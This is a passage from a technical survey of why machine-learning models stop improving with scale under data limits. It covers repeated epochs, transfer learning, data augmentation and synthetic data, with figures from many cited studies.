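A team that runs out of new examples can go through the old ones again. Each pass is called an epoch. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how much these extra passes help language models. They trained a model for several epochs on U unique tokens, so that it processed D tokens in total. They then looked up how many unique tokens, U′, a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss in one epoch. The value of a repeated token is

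(U′ − U) / (D − U)

which is 1 if repetition is as good as new data and 0 if it is useless. In a second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value fell to one half after four or five epochs when the model processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

Repetition can also make a model worse, which a formula that only discounts repeated tokens cannot represent. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) therefore add a penalty to the two-resource law:

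L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

R is the number of epochs after the first, and P is a fitted constant. The third term still shrinks with each epoch, but the penalty grows, and it grows faster for a large model with little unique data. Such a model can overfit, memorizing its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Chai and Xiong observed the same interaction on a fixed set of text, where the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

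Recommendation teams reach this limit early because they can't collect more behavior than their users produce. In *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict the next film a user would rate, using about 18 million interactions. Both a small model and one with 75.5 million parameters improved clearly in epochs 2 to 5 and only a little in epochs 6 to 12. Neither improved in epochs 13 to 30, and the larger model showed a growing risk of overfitting.

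Models that predict clicks can do much worse when they train on the same data again. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the test score of Alibaba's advertising model dropped sharply as soon as the second epoch began. Neither a smaller model nor two standard remedies for overfitting prevented the drop. Removing or merging rare ID codes reduced it but also lowered the best score. The rarer half of the codes accounted for only 2.5% of all occurrences, so many of them appeared only a few times in the training data.

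The researchers suggest that after one epoch, the learned numbers for these codes differ between examples the model has seen and examples it hasn't. In the second epoch, the later layers quickly adapt to the seen examples and get worse at predicting new ones. *Beyond One Epoch* (2026) adds that the numbers for a rare code partly record whether the user clicked in the training example containing it, so the later layers learn to rely on a clue that new examples lack.

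Newer designs can make further epochs useful. *LazFormer* (2026) resets the numbers for each code at the start of every epoch and keeps the rest of the model. *SORT* (2026) freezes these numbers after an earlier training stage and avoids the usual overfitting over three epochs. The one-epoch limit therefore comes from a common way of building click models, and not only from the data.

### Training data that differs from the goal

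A model can keep improving at its training task without improving the product. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes how Netflix enlarged a recommendation model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting its first and last layers, while keeping the data fixed. Netflix fitted a separate curve, with its own ceiling, to each of three kinds of task. The score, which has a maximum of 1, was higher when the right title appeared nearer the top of the list. For predicting what users would watch in the short term, the fitted ceiling was 0.604, and the best model had nearly reached it. For long-term taste, the ceiling was only 0.311, but a larger model still helped. The ceiling for the third kind was 1.075, which is above the maximum possible score, so these ceilings are rough guides.

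Changing the training target can also move a ceiling. Netflix often stores recommendations and shows them later, but it had trained the model to predict the very next title each user would watch. By the time a user sees the list, that prediction may be out of date. When Xu and colleagues simulated a 24-hour delay, the short-term score fell by 31%, while the score for long-term taste never changed by more than 4%. Better predictions of the next title would not solve this problem, so they trained the model to predict a set of upcoming titles instead, giving less weight to those further in the future.

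### Models that can't express the pattern, and faults in training

A model's design can keep it from improving with scale, as with Meta's advertising models, whose plateau moved when engineers changed the architecture. Engineers who train large models describe this as one of several constraints that a team has to satisfy at once before smooth scaling appears:

- The training objective has to keep rewarding better predictions. A classifier can often score well by using a small part of its input, and then has little left to learn.
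- The data has to contain finer and finer patterns that a model can learn, and these have to include the skills the team wants.
- The architecture has to be able to express those patterns and remain numerically stable as it grows.
- The training algorithm and its settings have to keep working at larger sizes.
- The hardware and code have to run all of this correctly.

Failing at any of these can produce a plateau that looks like a limit of scaling itself. On this view, researchers were slow to discover smooth scaling because enlarging only the model usually ran into one of the other constraints. This explanation comes mostly from experience training models, not from controlled experiments, and some details may be wrong.

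The most awkward faults ruin large models without harming small ones. A language model should predict each word from the words before it, but a bug can leak information about later words. This can happen when a layer chooses which words to process by comparing all the words in a passage. A small model may lack the capacity to exploit the leak, but a large one can learn to rely on it and then fail when it generates text, because the later words don't exist yet.

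Zhang, Hou and colleagues measured a milder version of this dependence on size. They changed how their recommendation models guard against overfitting and switched training algorithms partway through. Together, the two changes raised the loss of a 2-layer model slightly, from 5.601 to 5.625, so a team that tested them only at that size would have rejected them. In a 24-layer model, they lowered the loss from 4.750 to 4.718.

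### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a plateau, a team can make one change, keep everything else the same and see whether the error moves. Before testing any change, it should repeat a run with different random seeds to learn how large a difference chance alone produces. Rescoring is a sensible first test because it requires no training.

| Single change | If the score improves | If it does not |
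|---|---|---|
| Correct the test labels and rescore the same predictions | Wrong test labels hid some of the model's ability | The errors are probably real |
| Add new data of the same kind | Data is still scarce | Look at model size, noise, systematic label errors or the match with the goal |
| Enlarge the model on the same data | Model size was the limit | Data, noise, design or a fault is limiting it |
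| Replace repeated examples with new ones, for equally long training | Repetition was the problem | The model was not short of unique data |
| Swap in better-matched data, keeping the amount constant | The old data differed from the goal | The mismatch is small, or something else hides the gain |
| Correct the training labels | The model was learning systematic mistakes | The mistakes are few, or random enough to cancel out |
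| Try another design of similar size | The old design could not express the pattern | The limit probably lies in the data or the labels |

A small audit can rule out wrong labels as the cause of a plateau before anyone corrects a whole test set. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, had a listener check 197 clips and estimated that 97.1% of the labels were right. Its best model scored 86.1%, so a better model could still remove about 11 points of error. An audit should include some predictions that the test marked as correct, because a model may have learned the labels' mistakes, as with the scanned documents.

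When a larger model does no better, its training error helps explain why. If training error falls while test error rises, the model is overfitting and needs more unique data or fewer epochs. If both errors stay high, a fault is more likely. A common check is to train on a few dozen examples, which a working model should be able to memorize. Passing this check does not rule out a data leak, which makes the error look too low, so the team should also test the model under the conditions in which people will use it.

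Teams that can do training runs at several sizes can estimate some of these causes together. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes a formula with separate terms for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The formula separately counts the examples a model has processed and the unique examples available, so teams can use it to tell whether they need longer training or new data.

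When two constraints apply at once, as depth and width can in Meta's advertising model, changing one thing at a time may produce no gain. A team that sees no gain from single changes should therefore try the most plausible pairs of changes before it gives up.

If nothing helps, the most likely remaining cause is noise, and a team can test for it by asking several experts to label the same cases independently. Philippov and colleagues did this with 363 disputed examples of word senses, and three professional lexicographers all chose the same sense in only 35.5% of them. When the researchers merged senses with nearly the same meaning, full agreement rose to 63.1%. Some of the remaining error in this task comes from distinctions that experts don't draw consistently, and a larger model or more training data cannot fix that error.

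## Limits of transfer learning

Teams with little data usually take a model already trained on a large, general dataset (pretraining) and train it further on their own smaller dataset (fine-tuning). Engineers call this transfer learning, and they call the team's own task the downstream task. Pretraining usually helps a lot when the team has little data. The benefit shrinks as the team's dataset grows, and in some cases a pretrained model ends up worse than one trained from scratch.

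### How much data pretraining is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained Transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, while others had first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text.

To measure the benefit, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on D_F characters of Python and recorded its loss. They then used the learning curve of a from-scratch model of the same size to find how many characters that model would need to reach the same loss. Subtracting D_F from this number gives the effective data transferred, D_T, which is the extra Python that pretraining replaced. It followed a power law in both the fine-tuning data and the number of parameters, N:

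D_T = k·D_F^α·N^β

| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For example, a team might have 300,000 characters of Python and a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on text. D_F^α is then about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining is worth about 475 times the team's own data. In the measured curves for this case, the figure is closer to 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

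If the team collects ten times as much Python, D_T grows only by a factor of 10^0.18, or about 1.5. Pretraining is then equivalent to 72 times the team's data instead of 475. Doubling the Python adds only about 13% to the total effective data, so a fine-tuning curve can look almost flat at first, even though it starts far below the from-scratch curve.

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by about 2.4, roughly as much as 100 times the fine-tuning data would. When Hernandez and colleagues enlarged models trained from scratch but added no Python data, the loss stopped falling, as it does whenever data is fixed. The pretrained models kept improving with size, though more slowly than they would have with more data.

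Pretraining on code as well as text raises D_T in the example to about 550 million characters, nearly four times the figure for text alone. This advantage shrinks as the team's dataset grows, because α is smaller when the pretraining data includes code. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a small α as a sign that the pretraining data is close to the target data, and suggest measuring α with a few cheap runs before paying for more data.

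The formula in "Scaling Laws for Transfer" holds only when Python data is scarce, meaning at most 10% of what a model would need to come within about 1% of the loss it could reach with unlimited Python. The paper tested only Python as a target and did little tuning of the fine-tuning hyperparameters, so its constants are not a guide to other products.

### Ossification

Pretraining harmed the smallest models when Python training data was plentiful. With more than roughly 100 million characters of Python, models with about a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch model needed to get close to its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, suggesting that pretraining had left the parameters hard for later training to change. They noted that better tuning might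 have removed the disadvantage and that large models might behave differently.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested repeated pretraining data as a possible cause in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained language models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest copies of a small sample. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of training, an 800-million-parameter model did only about as well as one half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times did less damage, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times.

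Rough arithmetic may explain why repeating part of the training data damages a model. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. Suppose the larger model uses half its capacity to memorize repeated text that makes up a tenth of its training data. Its loss falls to zero on that tenth and rises to 2.2 on the rest, so its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Memorizing therefore lowers the training loss, although it makes the model worse on new text. A large repeated sample is too big to memorize, and a tiny one takes up little capacity, which would explain why samples of intermediate size do the most damage.

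Fine-tuning on Python repaired most of this damage. In the most extreme case, repeated tokens made up 90% of pretraining, and the model performed only as well on text as one 73 times smaller. After fine-tuning, it performed only as well on Python as a from-scratch model 1.6 times smaller. Repetition can therefore cause ossification, but the effect was modest even in this case, so it may not explain the 2021 result. Hernandez and colleagues called their causal evidence "medium" and did not test other kinds of repetition, such as near-identical documents.

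### Older evidence from image recognition

Researchers had seen the benefit of pretraining fade several years earlier, in image networks that are now far from the best available. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, pretrained 16 networks on ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on 12 other image datasets. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. On two of the datasets, however, the best network gained almost nothing:

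| Task | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying 196 kinds of car | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Identifying 100 kinds of aircraft | 88.8% | 89.0% |

These scores come from the full datasets, which have only 8,144 and 6,667 training images. When Kornblith and colleagues varied the amount of data, training from scratch on the aircraft images matched fine-tuning at just 1,600 examples, or 16 per class.

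Pretraining on ImageNet added little accuracy on the car dataset, even though ImageNet contains more pictures of cars. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps little when its labels don't require the distinctions that the downstream task needs. ImageNet sorts its cars into only 10 broad classes, such as sports cars, whereas the downstream task requires the make, model and year. Pretraining helped more with cats and dogs, whose breeds mostly have their own ImageNet classes.

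Pretraining still saved time where it no longer improved accuracy. Fine-tuning needed an average of 26 epochs across the datasets to get close to its best result, while training from scratch needed 444. Fine-tuning was 17 times faster when measured in training steps. A team with enough data of its own may still want a pretrained model just to save training time.

Another way to get more from transfer would be to use a better pretrained model. In the 2018 tests, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better downstream, with a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning. But their ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 71.6% to 80.8%. Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) looked at a much wider range in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, using results from more than 4,800 experiments that Google researchers had run for other purposes. The networks had 10 million to 10 billion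 parameters and were pretrained on either 14 million or 303 million images. As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on most of the downstream tasks leveled off well below 100%.

Abnar and colleagues described the relationship with a power law and a floor, fitted to the best models only:

e_down = k·(e_up)^c + e_floor

Here e_up is the error on the pretraining task, e_down is the error on the downstream task, and k and c are constants. The floor is the downstream error that would remain if the pretraining error reached zero. Suppose k is 0.5, c is 1 and the floor is 10%. Halving the pretraining error three times, from 40% to 5%, lowers the downstream error from 30% to 20%, then to 15%, and then to 12.5%.

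Noise in the downstream labels cannot fully account for this floor, because for the same downstream task and labels, the floor changed when the researchers switched to a different pretraining dataset or used more downstream examples per class. The match between the pretraining and downstream tasks also matters. Early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns that most tasks share, and later layers respond to more specialized ones. On two tasks that leveled off early, classifying bowel tissue and recognizing land use in overhead images, features from a middle layer worked at least as well as those from the last layer. Abnar and colleagues concluded that the pretrained networks lacked the specialized features that these tasks needed.

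Most of the tests used a frozen pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, with at most 25 examples per class. Such a classifier cannot add features that the network lacks. The floors were lower with more examples, which suggests that a team with thousands of examples might get below the floor by fine-tuning the whole network.

### More pretraining or more of the team's own data

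A team with a fixed budget has to decide whether to pay for more pretraining, for instance by licensing a model with more of it, or to label more examples. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a formula that separates the two:

L = (A·p^(−a) + G)·f^(−b) + E

L is the loss on the downstream data, p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the error floor, and A, a and b are constants. More pretraining shrinks A·p^(−a) toward zero but does not change G, the transfer gap. Only more fine-tuning data can reduce the loss that G causes.

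Barnett took a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned it on small samples from five datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from the fitted constants, show how much the reducible error falls when one resource is doubled, starting from the end of pretraining at 143,000 steps.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Doubling pretraining | Doubling fine-tuning data |
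|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The invented encyclopedia describes people in a fictional universe, so pretraining can't supply the facts, and even an unlimited amount more would remove only about 2% of the reducible error. A team with similar data, such as internal company records, would do better to spend its money on fine-tuning examples. For the mathematics papers, doubling the pretraining removes twice as much error as doubling the fine-tuning data, but a second run of 143,000 steps costs far more than a few more papers. But a team that can switch to a model with more pretraining gets that benefit cheaply.

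A small gap does not necessarily mean that the pretraining data resembles the target data. The cat genome dataset has a small gap, although DNA has little in common with text. Barnett attributes this to the dataset's high error floor of 2.68, which leaves little structure for any model to learn. Further pretraining hardly helps on this dataset because the pretraining term in the formula is already close to zero.

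These numbers are only a rough guide. The fine-tuning samples contained between 10 and 1,100 tokens, far fewer than most companies would use, and the 95% confidence interval for the mathematics papers' gap runs from 0 to 0.17. Barnett tested one model size and suggests that the gap may shrink in larger models, which would make pretraining more valuable than the table indicates.

### Negative transfer

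Pretraining can also make a model worse at a new task when the two tasks are too different, which is called negative transfer. In *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) calculated exactly when this happens for a very simple model, the perceptron, a one-layer network that multiplies each input by a weight and makes a prediction from the sum.

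In their model, each task has a hidden list of true weights that determines its correct answers. The similarity of two tasks, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 for unrelated tasks and 1 for tasks whose lists point the same way. A perceptron first learns the source task, which represents pretraining. The researchers then copy some or all of its weights to a second perceptron, hold them fixed, and train the remaining weights on the target task.

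Copied weights are wrong to the extent that the tasks differ. Newly trained weights are wrong to the extent that target data is scarce. Copying helps when the first error is smaller, and the switch from harm to benefit happens at a sharp threshold. For yes-or-no labels and the simplest training method (squared error with no penalty on large weights), their general formula becomes

ρ_c = 1 − 0.285·[1/(r_t − 1) − 1/(r_s − 1)]

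where r_t and r_s are the numbers of target and source examples per weight, both greater than 1. Copying helps only if ρ is greater than ρ_c. With 2 target examples and 4 source examples per weight, the threshold is 0.81. With 3 target examples it rises to 0.95, because the team's own data now gives better weights. If the target task has more data than the source task, the threshold exceeds 1, which no pair of tasks can reach, so copying always hurts. In a regression version of the problem, the best share of weights to copy jumps from none to all at the threshold.

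A team cannot use this threshold to decide whether to fine-tune a real network, because calculating ρ requires the task's true weights, which nobody knows. The model's inputs are unstructured random numbers, and the result is exact only as the numbers of inputs and examples grow without limit. The threshold also applies to copied weights that stay fixed, while fine-tuning normally lets all the weights change. When Dhifallah and Lu instead discouraged the new weights from moving far from the old ones, errors were generally lower than with fixed copies. Most importantly, deep networks benefit from pretraining largely because they can reuse features learned on one task for another, and a perceptron has no intermediate layers in which to learn such features.

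In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer network to sort handwritten letters into two groups. They then replaced one letter in each group and retrained only the second layer. This network outperformed one trained from scratch by up to 15 percentage points when there were few examples, but the network trained from scratch did better when there were many.

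Gerace and colleagues reproduced this crossover with artificial data, which let them set how similar the tasks were. When the tasks were too different, the transferred features did worse than random ones. Fine-tuning all the weights helped when there was enough target data but otherwise caused overfitting. Transfer also worked better from a complex task to a simple one than the other way round. The same broad patterns appeared in several experiments on real images, which makes them more credible than the perceptron's exact threshold. However, Gerace and colleagues say that their maps of where transfer helps cannot predict results on real data in practice.

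### Lower pretraining loss, worse results

Two studies from 2026 found that pretraining can go on too long even while the pretraining loss keeps falling. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) pretrained models on molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. The models learned to fill in hidden symbols. The researchers then tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's quantum properties or whether it acts against HIV.

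Pretraining loss fell whenever model size, data or training length increased, but downstream results depended on which of these increased. Larger models usually did better. Going from 0.7 billion to 2.7 billion tokens of pretraining data also helped in most cases, but at 5.3 billion tokens the gains shrank or reversed. In a run of four epochs on 42.4 billion tokens, average downstream results peaked before the end of the first epoch. After that, fine-tuned models stopped improving, and simple classifiers trained on the frozen model tended to get worse. For those classifiers, lower pretraining loss was associated with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

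The models also kept getting better at filling in hidden symbols in the downstream molecules, so unfamiliar molecules do not explain the mismatch. Improving at this skill did not help the models with these tasks. Model size may be part of the problem, because the tests of more data and longer training used a model with only 4.87 million parameters. A larger model might have kept improving for longer.

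Brain signals gave a similar result with larger models. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers in Shanghai, including a team at Microsoft, report in *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) that they pretrained ten models with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters on up to 79,910 hours of recordings. They tested them on 23 tasks, including sleep staging and emotion recognition. In several runs, accuracy fell during the later part of pretraining:

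| Model and test | Epochs | Pretraining loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million parameters, fine-tuned | 29 to 49 | 6.214 to 6.079 | 59.05% to 57.07% |
| 5.8 million parameters, frozen | 9 to 49 | 8.322 to 7.949 | 52.98% to 51.71% |

The first row probably exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the researchers picked epoch 29 as the version with the highest downstream score. But another model of the same size, pretrained on different data, also lost about two points and did worse on 16 of the 23 tasks.

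More recordings could also hurt performance. The smallest model scored 56.35% after pretraining on about 16,000 hours and 55.34% after pretraining on all 79,910. Every run lasted 50 epochs, so the larger dataset also meant more training steps, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. From 12 such results, the researchers estimate that the best amount of data is about 22,000 hours for a model with 5.8 million parameters and 40,000 hours for one with 46 million, but 12 results are too few to establish how the best amount grows with model size. Within each collection of recordings, increasing the model from 5.8 million to 369 million parameters raised fine-tuned accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

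The variety of the recordings seems to matter more than the total hours. The smallest model reached 54.54% with about 5,000 hours sampled from a collection of 521 datasets, but only 52.91% with 25,067 hours from nine datasets, most of them clinical. A team planning its own pretraining may therefore gain more from new sources than from more hours from the same hospital.

None of this is negative transfer, because a model of the smallest size with no pretraining scored 44.70%, about eight points below even the weakest of the fully pretrained versions. Excessive pretraining lowered these models' scores by a point or two, much less than pretraining had raised them. A team that watches only the pretraining loss will not notice this drop, and Sagawa and Kojima found that two pretraining metrics more elaborate than the loss did not reliably predict downstream results either. They recommend testing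 saved versions of the model on a small validation set from the target task. The team should then measure the chosen version on separate test data, because its validation score may be partly luck.

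## Limits of data augmentation and synthetic data

A team that runs out of real examples can alter the ones it has, for instance by mirroring or cropping photographs (data augmentation), or produce new ones with a generative model or a simulator (synthetic data). Both usually help at first, but the gains usually shrink or stop as the team adds more.

### What an altered copy adds

Training on a mirrored photograph of a cat gives a model something the engineer already knows, that swapping left and right doesn't change the label. The mirrored copy doesn't show a new cat, so once the model has learned this rule, further mirrored copies add little. Some alterations also make the model worse, because they produce images unlike any it will process in use.

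Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured both effects on CINIC-10, a public collection of about 200,000 small images in ten classes. They replaced each of 48,000 training images with a fixed number of randomly altered copies, trained the same network for the same number of steps each time, and worked out how many unaltered images would have given the same accuracy. The table shows that number as a multiple of 48,000, so 1.55 means the altered set was worth about 74,000 unaltered images.

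| Alteration | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies | 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring at random | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Random crops | 0.98 | 1.90 | 2.36 | 2.54 | 2.74 |
| TrivialAug | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Mirroring soon stops helping because each picture has only two versions. Training on a set that contained every picture and its mirror image once scored 1.89, and mirroring pictures at random on every pass through the data scored 1.88. Cropping, which shifts the picture by a few pixels, produces more versions, and its benefit levels off later.

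TrivialAug picks at random from 14 changes to a picture's colors or geometry. One altered copy is worth less than the original, and it takes about four copies for the added variety to outweigh the distortion. Blur never helps because it distorts pictures without adding much variety. Turning every picture upside down had the most extreme effect, making 48,000 images worth only about 2,400 unaltered ones. But a set containing each picture both upright and upside down was worth 1.30 times the original set, so even an unrealistic alteration can help when the real pictures are kept.

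### The exchange rate

To follow these gains as a dataset grows, Geiping and colleagues defined an exchange rate between augmentation and real data:

extra examples = f_ref^(−1)(f_aug(x)) − x

Here x is the number of real examples, f_ref is the learning curve without augmentation, and f_aug is the curve with it. The inverse, f_ref^(−1), gives the number of unaltered examples needed to reach a given score.

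Take two invented curves for the error rate in percent:

f_ref(x) = 5 + 1000/√x

f_aug(x) = 7 + 600/√x

With 10,000 real images, the augmented model has an error of 7 + 6 = 13%. To reach 13% without augmentation, 1000/√x has to equal 8, so x is 125², or 15,625. The augmentation is worth 5,625 extra images. The same calculation at other sizes gives:

| Real images | Error without augmentation | Error with augmentation | Extra images |
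|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 25% | 19% | about 2,600 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 13% | 5,625 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 90,000 | 8.3% | 9% | −27,500 |

The second curve has a smaller constant, 600 instead of 1,000, because variety partly substitutes for data. It also has a higher error floor, 7% instead of 5%, because the unrealistic copies keep causing errors however many real images the team collects. The second curve therefore shows lower error when the team has few real images and higher error when it has many.

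The measured curves had a similar shape. TrivialAug combined with mirroring and crops was worth the most at around 50,000 real images, where it was worth about 100,000 extra images based on the fitted curves. A direct comparison of scores at 48,000 images gave about 144,000, so these values are rough. As the number of real images grew further, its value fell faster than that of any milder alteration. Mirroring was worth less on small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, though that figure is extrapolated because the largest training set had 193,523. Geiping and colleagues conclude that varied but unrealistic augmentations give large gains on small datasets but hurt performance on large ones.

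Even realistic augmentation becomes less useful as the amount of real data grows, because part of its benefit doesn't come from what the alterations teach the network. The researchers also built networks that treat a picture and its mirror image identically by design, so they don't have to learn the symmetry. On small and medium datasets, these did worse than ordinary networks trained with mirrored images, but they caught up on large ones. The researchers attribute this to the noise that random alterations add to training, which reduces overfitting but matters less when there is plenty of real data.

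Unrealistic augmentations can be worth keeping when users' data will differ from the training data. According to the fitted curves, TrivialAug helped more on test images with blur and other damage than any number of additional clean images would. On the same test, training on the 48,000 images with both mirroring and crops worked only as well as training on 12,000 images without them. A company whose cameras get dirty may therefore want augmentations that don't improve results on its clean validation set.

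The benefit does not fade in every study. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that augmentation on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, worked like having 1.8 times as much data at every dataset size. A constant multiplier does not change the learning curve's floor or exponent, but it cuts the reducible error by a fixed share, about a quarter when the exponent is 0.5. The two results may be compatible. Hoiem and colleagues used only crops and mirroring, which are realistic, and at most 1,600 images per class. TrivialAug's value on CINIC-10 peaked at about 5,000 images per class, so the scene data may have been too scarce for a decline to show.

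### Synthetic images

A generative model is usually trained on far more pictures than the team owns, so its output can contain things that altered copies of the team's pictures would not. Whether it does depends on how the team uses the model. In several recent studies, the model mostly reworked the team's own pictures, and performance soon stopped improving.

*Geometrically Constrained Stenosis Editing in Coronary Angiography via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that draws new stenoses, or narrowed stretches of artery, into real X-ray images of the heart's arteries and leaves the rest of each image unchanged. On ARCADE, a public dataset with 1,000 training images, a standard detector called YOLOv8 had a mean average precision of 0.525 out of 1 when trained on the real images alone and 0.727 when trained on real and synthetic images together.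 Gains leveled off at about one synthetic image per real one. The researchers attribute this to limited diversity, which is plausible because every synthetic image shows the arteries of a patient who is already in the training set.

More synthetic data can even make a model worse. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to recognize 103 rare genetic conditions from children's faces, using only synthetic portraits, and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy peaked at 6,000 or 8,000 portraits in every network and fell at 10,000:

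| Network | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | Real photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 8.1% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| DenseNet | 7.8% | 9.4% | 11.5% | 4.4% | 15.9% |
| CLIP | 6.2% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 3.1% |

This is weak evidence that there can be too much synthetic data, because Feng and colleagues added the portraits in order of similarity to real patients with the same condition, starting with the most similar. The last 2,000 were therefore also the least similar. The drop was steep enough that five of the six networks did worse with 10,000 portraits than with 2,000, which suggests a problem with the late additions more than with their number. Adding portraits in random order would separate the two explanations.

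With aircraft, the effect of synthetic images on accuracy depended on which part of the picture the generator changed. In *Does Feasibility Matter?*, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) edited photographs from FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset for telling aircraft models apart, changing either the background, the aircraft's color or its surface texture, one at a time. They then fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text. Real photographs alone gave an accuracy of 84.5%. With five synthetic images for each real one, edited backgrounds raised accuracy to between 88.0% and 88.4%, while new colors gave 84.0% to 84.6% and new textures about 84%.

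The researchers also varied the ratio from 1:1 to 5:1. New backgrounds helped at every ratio. Scores with new colors and textures peaked at lower ratios, slightly above the real-only score, and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that edits to the object can erase the details that identify its class. A background edit leaves those details alone and teaches the model to ignore the surroundings. Realism does not explain the difference, because impossible backgrounds for an aircraft helped as much as plausible ones, and by the researchers' similarity measures, new backgrounds changed the pictures more than new colors or textures did. On photographs of cats and dogs, where the model already scored 95.2%, new backgrounds added only 0.1 points.

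Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found no plateau in *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*. They trained YOLOv8 on 128 real ImageNet photographs plus synthetic images to detect 20 kinds of object. Results were still improving at ten synthetic images per real one, the highest ratio they tested.

Two features of their setup probably explain why. The generator followed captions and outlines from real photographs outside the 128, in effect passing on information from a larger real dataset, so each synthetic image could show an arrangement of objects that the detector had not seen. The researchers also drew an average of half of each training batch from the real images, however many synthetic ones there were, which kept the synthetic images from dominating training. A team with only 128 photographs and no others to take outlines from is unlikely to get the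 same curve.

### Synthetic text

Synthetic data for language models is usually training text written by another model. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics with a system called SynthLLM. The system selects mathematical web pages, extracts concepts from them, and combines concepts from different pages into new questions, which a language model answers. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million of these examples, or about 4.5 billion tokens.

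Error on MATH, a set of competition problems, followed a power law with an adjustment for what the model already knew before this training. The fitted curves correctly predicted the scores of the largest runs, and Qin and colleagues extended them much further:

| Synthetic tokens | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (tested) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 50 billion (predicted) | 74.7% | 78.6% |
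| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

The study reports that gains level off near 300 billion tokens, but this plateau is extrapolated from the floor in the fitted formula and lies about 67 times beyond the largest run. The formula also predicts that gains shrink gradually throughout, with no distinct change at 300 billion. The last two rows add further doubt because they show the 3-billion-parameter model overtaking the larger one. That is possible, but a small error in the fitted floors is a more likely cause. The study is good evidence that synthetic mathematics problems keep helping up to a few billion tokens, but weak evidence about where the gains stop.

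Qin and colleagues also left out the cost of writing the data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. They studied rewriting, in which a model turns an existing document into a tutorial, a table, a list of questions and answers or an explanation of mathematics. Their law extends the two-resource formula:

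L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

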